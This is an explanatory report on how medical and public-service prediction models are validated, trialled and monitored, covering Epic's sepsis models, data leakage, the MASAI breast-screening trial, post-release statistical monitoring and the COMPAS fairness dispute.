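Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh didn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but he thought its definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports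 that Epic disputed the study, objecting to its low threshold and lack of local tuning. The threshold does affect the number of false alarms, but the study's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and the AUC does not depend on a threshold.

Results outside Michigan were similar. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of this version and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

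### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it would not have in time to make a useful prediction. It may have made the first version of Epic's sepsis model look more accurate than it was, because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospital stays by counting only the predictions made before a cutoff, then moving that cutoff earlier and earlier.

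| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's alerts were therefore often about patients whom clinicians were already testing or treating. Timing may explain part of the drop to 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas the typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far longer to reach a high score.

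Leakage can be cruder. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Diagnostic codes cause a similar problem. Coders usually enter them after discharge, for billing, and the codes do not record when the doctor made the diagnosis, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* points out. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 40.2% of published models for outcomes within a hospital stay used such codes. In its own models for predicting deaths in hospital, the most informative codes included brain death.

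A silent trial, which runs the model on live patients but hides its output from staff, would expose this error at once because nobody has entered the final codes yet. External validation on another hospital's old records would not reveal it, because those records also contain the final codes.

Kapoor and Narayanan searched for published reviews that reported such errors and found 22, covering 17 fields and 294 affected papers. They sort the errors into eight types. Some come from poor separation of training and test data, as when images of the same patient appear in both. Others come from inputs the model should not have, or from test data that do not represent the people the claim is about. One study of autism, for example, left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed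 648 affected papers in 30 fields. These totals show that peer review often misses leakage, but not how common leakage is, because the search was for fields where someone had already found errors. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four papers on predicting civil wars, the complex models lost their advantage over a decades-old statistical method.

### The later version of the Epic model

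Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). That study tested the new version in four US health systems after it had gone live. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running it silently in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates silent scores from three hospitals near Boston and cites an earlier study of 35,076 emergency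 visits, which found an AUC of 0.90.

| Study | Hospital visits | Trained on local records | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, and the old one had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. The new one also depends less on what doctors have already done. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues removed predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It did fall, to 0.75, when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, which doctors also order when they suspect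 sepsis.

Comparing these AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement, because the studies count different patients. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with a severe infection. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores and patients under three standard definitions.

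The sensitivities in the four-system study leave out some patients too. The new version is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who had no blood count and met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of all cases.

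Hospitals can't copy each other's thresholds for sepsis scores. The threshold that identified 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The scores also don't work as probabilities. Dutta and colleagues found an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller gap.

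Another difficulty is that the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies reduce each stay to a single score. Tuttle and colleagues first used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The other two studies found higher AUCs for individual predictions, between 0.75 and 0.86 over similar periods. One likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the tendency of sepsis to appear early could not raise the model's AUC.

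Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours so that staff are interrupted less often. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

All these measures compare a prediction with a recorded outcome, so they cannot show whether that outcome was the right one to predict. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published the best-known example, a study of a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites industry estimates that such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was meant to find the sickest patients, but it predicted patients' future health costs.

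Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one costs $9,000 a year and the other costs $6,000 because they find it harder to see a doctor. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost will place the second patient lower, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. Health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so it would have passed an accuracy check, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a figure that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

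The researchers discovered this only because they could compare the scores with other data, such as each patient's number of chronic conditions. They studied one algorithm at one hospital, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The same weakness affects any score whose target depends on how people are treated, including reoffending scores that predict arrests.

### Weather forecasts as a contrast

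Weather forecasting has few of these problems, because outcomes are known within days and forecasts do not change them. Forecasting centres have also exchanged and published their scores for decades, so outsiders can compare them.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained its AI model, AIFS, on a reconstruction of global weather since 1979. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes testing the model on later dates than those it learned from. Splitting by date is essential because the weather on consecutive days is often nearly the same, so a random split would test the model on days much like those in its training data. The centre compared the forecasts with measurements from weather balloons and surface stations, as well as with its own analyses. It also ran AIFS daily beside its physics-based model for more than a year, and published the results,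 before declaring the AI model operational on 25 February 2025. It reported that AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. The centre still runs both models and publishes scores for both.

Even a good public score can favour unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to hit town A or town B. A forecast that puts it in A has a total squared error across the two towns of 0 if it is right and 100 + 100 = 200 if it is wrong, for an average of 100. A blurred forecast of strength 5 in both towns always has a total of 25 + 25 = 50, so it scores better, although no such storm can happen. AI models trained to minimise squared error tend to blur their longer-range forecasts in this way. In July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version of AIFS, which produces many separate forecasts and is trained using a score that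 rewards a realistic spread among them.

A model with good average scores can also fail to forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model developed by Nvidia and others, without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, then tested it on category 5 storms. It failed to predict their strength, even though its scores for global weather were about as good as those of a version trained on the full dataset. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model had some success there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

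In 2025, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reached a compatible result for record-breaking heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast these records better than several leading AI models, which tended to underestimate how extreme the records would be. Neither study tested AIFS, but it learns from the same kind of data as the models they tested. The results are a good reason to keep a physics-based model running, because the laws of physics also apply to unprecedented storms.

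### Judging fit to a new hospital

A hospital considering a predictive model may have patients who differ from those the model was trained on. If the model does badly in an external validation, the AUC alone can't show whether the model is faulty or the patients are unlike those it was built for.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to check whether a prediction model fails at a new hospital because the patients there differ from those it was developed on. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the original patients' data. It reconstructs unfamiliar patients' data poorly, so a larger error indicates a more unusual patient. The hospital then tests the prediction model separately on familiar and unfamiliar patients. If the model fails only on unfamiliar patients, the hospital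 can retrain it or restrict its use. If it also fails on familiar patients, the model may have been poor from the start, or the link between readings and outcome may have changed. The developer can share the autoencoder without sharing patient records.

The researchers tried this on Dutch data on deaths after heart valve procedures. In some cases the model performed well for part of the population even though its overall result was poor, and in others it did badly for one group even though its overall result was acceptable. A hospital would still need enough recorded outcomes in each group, which is difficult when deaths are rare.

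Others want a fixed set of tests that every model must pass before use. Existing guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI list what researchers should report but set no pass mark. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, propose one that covers five questions:

- Does the output stay the same when a hospital records the same facts in a different format?
- Does the model work equally well for different groups of patients?
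- How many patients' results change when the hospital moves the threshold?
- Do the predictions agree with an independent measure of need?
- Is the software fast enough, and are its explanations consistent?

The question about need is meant to catch errors like the one in the health-cost algorithm, but it only prompts a closer look and cannot fail a model. The other tests return a pass, a fail or "inconclusive", depending on the statistical uncertainty. On records of 99,492 US hospital patients with diabetes, a model easily passed the test of recording formats. But its AUC differed by 0.26 between groups, and moving the threshold changed the result for up to 49% of patients. A single accuracy figure would not have revealed either problem. The pass marks are still a matter of judgement, and the trials used public data sets, some of them decades old, so it is not yet known whether the tests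 can predict which models will fail in a working hospital.

### Accuracy and benefit

An accurate model helps a patient only if someone acts on its output and the action does more good than what would have happened anyway. The 2021 Michigan study gives a rough idea of how rarely that may happen. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time. It sent alerts for 6,971 hospital stays, so about one in 38 of them involved a patient whose treatment was late. Old records cannot show whether doctors would have responded to those 183 alerts, or how many unnecessary antibiotics the other alerts would have led to.

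Records become harder to interpret once a model is in use, because its alerts can influence what doctors order. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who might not have needed them, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems did not change after they adopted the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. The study was not designed to measure deaths, and finding out whether the alerts save lives requires comparing patients treated with and without them, ideally in a randomised trial.

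## Trials and monitoring of predictive systems in use

Hospitals can introduce a predictive model in steps, to find its faults before many patients depend on it. The first step is a silent trial, in which staff do not see the model's output. In a limited pilot, a few staff see the output and researchers record what they do with it. A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after the hospital starts using the model. A randomised trial randomly assigns people to be treated with or without the model and compares the two groups over the same period.

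### Silent trials and pilots

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues describe a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery for a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original records. The researchers then ran it silently on 150 new patients in Toronto. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

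The new patients were younger, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model this information barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets, and it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial with 202 patients. Testing the model on more of the original images would not have exposed the fault.

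A silent trial can also supply evidence for a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation in which a chest X-ray tool's output was hidden from radiologists. The findings were then used to prepare the safety case that DCB0160 requires of the hospital.

There is no standard way to run a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Most reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what clinicians on site had established. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, calls the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

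Unlike a silent trial, a pilot can show how staff respond to the model. Duke University Hospital ran its Sepsis Watch system in a six-month pilot. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the system was available 99.34% of the time, which means it was unavailable for about 29 hours. On an average day, 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk, so the hospital could judge how much work the system would create.

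Pilots can also show that users don't know how to act on a prediction. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, researchers gave staff live predictions of which patients would die after surgery. Staff seldom intervened, and the pilot showed no clinical value. Staff can respond to a sepsis alert with tests and antibiotics, but a high risk of death often has no obvious remedy.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

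The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is one of the largest randomised trials of a predictive system. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI software called Transpara.

The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no sign that AI support reduced detection.

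*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

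| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. The small rise in recalls could be due to chance.

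Interval cancers were the main outcome because they tend to be aggressive. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support passed this test, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers. The heading "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is accurate about the count but overstates the statistical evidence.

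The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338 ÷ 420. The AI group had 65 more cancers in total than the other group (420 compared with 355), although random assignment should have made the two groups nearly alike. Chance may explain some of the extra cancers. Most of the rest are probably either cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening, which is a benefit, or cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

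The types of cancer suggest that early detection explains much of the difference. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The next screening round will provide better evidence, because the double-reading group should then have more cancers than the AI group if AI support brought diagnoses forward. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

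Predictions can also direct women to an additional test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women with clear mammograms whom AI had rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This supports scanning the women the AI selects, but it doesn't show that the AI selects them better than another method would, such as choosing women with dense breasts.

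### Sepsis alerts without randomisation

The evidence that sepsis alerts save lives comes largely from weaker study designs. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied an alert called COMPOSER in two San Diego emergency departments. Doctors first reviewed its output in a silent trial. From 7 December 2022, nurses who opened a high-risk patient's chart saw a warning and the main reasons for it.

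In the 705 days before the launch, 10.3% of 5,065 sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with 9.5% of 1,152 in the 145 days after it. The difference of 0.8 percentage points, or about nine deaths, could easily be due to chance, because its 95% interval runs from a 2.7-point decrease to a 1.1-point increase.

The study reports a larger benefit, of 1.9 percentage points or 22 lives, because it compares the 9.5% with an estimated 11.4% without the alert. That estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusted for the season, the number of patients, COVID-19 infections and other factors. Some adjustment makes sense, since sepsis patients do worse in winter and the five months with the alert ran from December to April. But more than half of the reported benefit depends on the adjustment, and the earlier period included only two winters, both during the pandemic.

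As with Epic's later model, the alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis, because the study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. The hospitals recorded 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 afterwards, which adds up to about 110 extra patients. If all of them were mild cases who survived anyway, the death rate among the others would be

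109 ÷ (1,152 − 110) = 10.5%

or slightly higher than before the alert. This is an extreme assumption. Winter may explain the extra patients, four days of antibiotics is a long course for a false alarm, and the typical severity score did not change. Still, a small shift of this kind would be enough to distort the result.

In *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) also note that staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching, and that deaths fell at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same period and did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

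The study offers a plausible explanation for a benefit. Nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately after more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Nurses answered 94.1% of the alerts, whereas staff at one health system acknowledged just 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

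*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins University, caught 82% of sepsis cases, and that clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. In a study of more than 590,000 hospital visits, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the result concerns the speed of the response. Staff may respond late because the ward is overcrowded or the patient's symptoms are confusing, and either could itself raise the risk of death.

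*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Pooling reduces the effect of chance but does not remove a bias that the studies share. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand that avoided most of these problems. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% with standard care. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but faster antibiotics do not by themselves show that alerts save lives.

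### Accurate predictions that changed nothing

In the Perioperative ORACLE trial, researchers randomised whether clinicians could see machine-learning predictions for surgical patients. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* reports that the predictions did not improve the clinicians' performance, because clinicians relied on their own estimates. *Unsupervised machine learning for cardiovascular disease* reports that using GRACE, a well-validated score for heart patients, also did not improve outcomes in trials.

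A little arithmetic shows how an accurate model can have almost no effect. Suppose a model flags 60% of the patients who will deteriorate, staff change the treatment of 20% of those it flags, and the change works for 25% of them. The model then prevents

0.6 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 3%

of the cases. If 10% of patients would otherwise deteriorate, the rate falls to 9.7%, and a trial would need about 155,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that finds no benefit may therefore have missed a small one. For a hospital, it may be more useful to improve the response to alerts than to improve the model.

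Weaker studies can make such tools look better than they are. For scores that predict pressure sores, *Accuracy and clinical effectiveness of risk prediction tools for pressure injury occurrence* found that the only studies suggesting a benefit were non-randomised and probably biased. The two randomised trials it discusses also had a high risk of bias, so it is still unclear whether the scores help patients.

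### Monitoring after release

A trial tests a model on current patients and practices, and both can change afterwards. Guan and colleagues describe a study that used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland to examine models that predicted deaths in hospital. The models stayed effective for more than a year after training, but their performance gradually declined.

Staff can monitor a model's inputs without waiting for outcomes. The San Diego team tracks the median of every input and checks that it stays within set limits. If a laboratory switched from reporting lactate in millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, the values would become about nine times as high, and the check would quickly reveal the change. The team can also monitor the model's scores. Guan and colleagues explain that a change in the distribution of scores is a warning sign even when nobody yet knows which predictions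 were right.

Neither check measures accuracy, which requires knowing the true outcomes, or labels. The San Diego team gets sepsis labels soon enough to review its model's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks, but a breast-screening programme may wait two years to learn of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some outcomes are never recorded unless someone looks for them. If 1% of the patients a model did not flag have an unrecorded illness, a doctor who reviews 500 of their charts will find only about five cases.

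Medical monitoring is often manual and sporadic, and few tools come with a plan for it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose basing it on two kinds of hypothesis test. A hypothesis test starts from a default assumption and rejects it only if the data would be unlikely under it. The first test assumes that the data have the same distribution as before release. The second assumes that any loss of performance is tolerable:

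M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

Here M₀ is the model's performance before release, M₁ its performance now, and τ the largest drop that clinicians would accept.

The two tests can give different results because, with enough patients, the first will detect even a trivial change, such as a slight rise in average age, that does not worsen the model's performance. In the proposed procedure, a significant change in the data leads to a test of performance and then a search for the patients affected. This reduces the number of labels needed, but checking inputs alone would miss a change in the relationship between readings and disease. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for that relationship, which also requires labels.

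Suppose a sepsis model had a sensitivity of 80% before release and the hospital will tolerate a drop of 5 points. The default assumption is then that the sensitivity is still at least 75%. In the first month, the model flags 70 of 100 sepsis patients. The test statistic is

(0.70 − 0.75) ÷ √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 100) = −1.15

To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5%, the hospital should act only if the result is below −1.645, so it can't yet conclude that the drop exceeds its limit. If the model flags 280 of 400 patients over four months, the share is the same but the statistic is −2.31, and the hospital should investigate. (The calculation treats the original 80% as exact, which it would not be in practice.)

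If the true sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the hospital needs about 480 sepsis patients for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At the rate in the San Diego study, two emergency departments would see that many in two months, while a small hospital with ten sepsis patients a month would take four years. A fall to 50% would show up after about 20 patients. Small hospitals can therefore detect a broken model on their own but probably need to pool their data to detect a slow decline.

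Repeated testing also creates false alarms. A hospital that tests 40 stable inputs every week, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will get about two false alarms a week. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that limit false alarms across many tests. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is still little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, change and retire their models in routine practice.

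### When a correct alert looks wrong

Monitoring becomes harder when a model works, because staff who act on a correct alert may prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 50 of those 100 would fall seriously ill without treatment. Of the 900 patients it does not flag, 10 fall seriously ill. Staff treat all 100 flagged patients, and treatment prevents 60% of the 50 expected illnesses.

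| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If staff act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who fall ill | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who fall ill | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but the hospital's records show only the second, so a monitor would report a serious decline. A perfect treatment would reduce both measures to zero. Retraining on these records could harm patients. The new model would assign such patients a 20% risk, and staff might then stop treating them, in which case 30 more people would fall ill.

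The most direct remedy is to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients and compare predictions with outcomes in that sample. *TRIAGE* recommends silent running because it can detect drift without influencing care. But the patients in the sample lose the benefit of the alerts. To estimate the positive predictive value to within 10 percentage points, the hospital in the example would have to hide about 96 alerts. About 48 of those patients would fall ill, compared with 19 if the alerts were shown, so the measurement would lead to about 29 avoidable illnesses.

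Doctors generally consider randomisation ethical only while they are unsure which group will do better. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that silent trials complicate both this condition and informed consent, because staff can't see predictions for some patients that they might have acted on. Hiding alerts is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether they help, and very hard to defend once a trial has shown that they save lives. A hospital could reduce the harm by hiding only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn little about the model's performance in the sickest patients.

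Other remedies don't require withholding alerts, but they depend on assumptions. Analysts can correct for treatment if they know how well it works. For example, if 20 patients fall ill despite a treatment that prevents 60% of illnesses, about 50 would have fallen ill without it (20 ÷ 0.4). If the analysts wrongly believed that the treatment prevents 40%, they would estimate about 33. Doctors can instead review charts and judge whether each flagged patient needed treatment, although the alert may influence their judgement. A hospital can also check the model's performance at another hospital that hasn't switched it on, if the patients there are similar.

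Evaluating a new version by running it silently beside the old one can still give biased results, because the old version's alerts change the outcomes used to judge the new one.

### Controlling updates

When monitoring shows a real decline in performance, the developer may need to retrain the model, which can introduce new faults. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets a maker obtain approval for specified changes in advance. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

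Under the guidance, a maker should describe each planned change, explain how it will make and test the change, and assess the risks and benefits. The explanation should cover the data for retraining and testing, the pass marks, and how the update will reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new application. Changes that fall outside the plan or fail its tests do not qualify.

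For example, the maker of a mammography model might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The plan could require that sensitivity on a fixed set of mammograms not fall by more than one percentage point in any age group. The plan could not cover changing the software from assisting radiologists to clearing mammograms without one, because that would be a new use.

Tests on stored images may miss the effects of an update on a screening programme. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its AI software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 and found that the share of screen-detected cancers with the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. MASAI used the top score to select mammograms for a second radiologist to read. An update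 can therefore change both the radiologists' workload and which cancers get a second reading, and only a test with radiologists can show the combined effect.

The San Diego team adopted its own change control plan, which requires retraining if performance falls below set limits. It had not needed to retrain the model when it published its results. Such a plan works only if the team can measure performance correctly, and an effective alert makes that difficult because successful treatment can make the model's performance appear to decline. A hospital with a fixed retraining rule should check for this effect before retraining.

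## Outside audits of risk scores in public services and banking

Hospitals that run trials usually examine their own models. Courts and welfare offices do so less often, and the people they score rarely learn how the scores work. Much of the public evidence about these scores therefore comes from outsiders, mainly journalists and academics. Large banks have staff who look for faults in models their colleagues built.

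### The COMPAS reoffending score

US courts use COMPAS, a set of scores from the company Northpointe, to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. None of the questions asks about race.

ProPublica's reporters used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared these scores with arrests over the following two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

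| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| Share of predictions of reoffending that were right | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (share of those who did not reoffend but scored medium or high) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of those who reoffended but scored low) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as White ones to have a medium or high score. A separate score for violent crime was much less accurate. Only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*.

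Northpointe replied that the score was fair because it was about equally predictive for both groups, as the second row shows. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood hardly depended on race. But a defendant who will not reoffend worries about getting a high score anyway, and the chance of that depended heavily on race.

### Why a score cannot satisfy both sides

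Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that the two kinds of fairness conflict. The quantities in the table are tied together by

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, PPV the share of positive predictions that are right, and p the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

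Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of positive predictions are correct and the score misses 40% of those who reoffend.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = 17% |

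To bring the first group's rate down to 17% without missing more reoffenders, the score would have to be right about 78% of the time when it flagged someone in that group, compared with 60% in the other. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that are calibrated in each group.

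The formula also shows that base rates can explain most of the gap ProPublica found in Broward County. With a PPV of 61% and an FNR of 37% in both groups, base rates of 51% and 39% give false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. But these base rates count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

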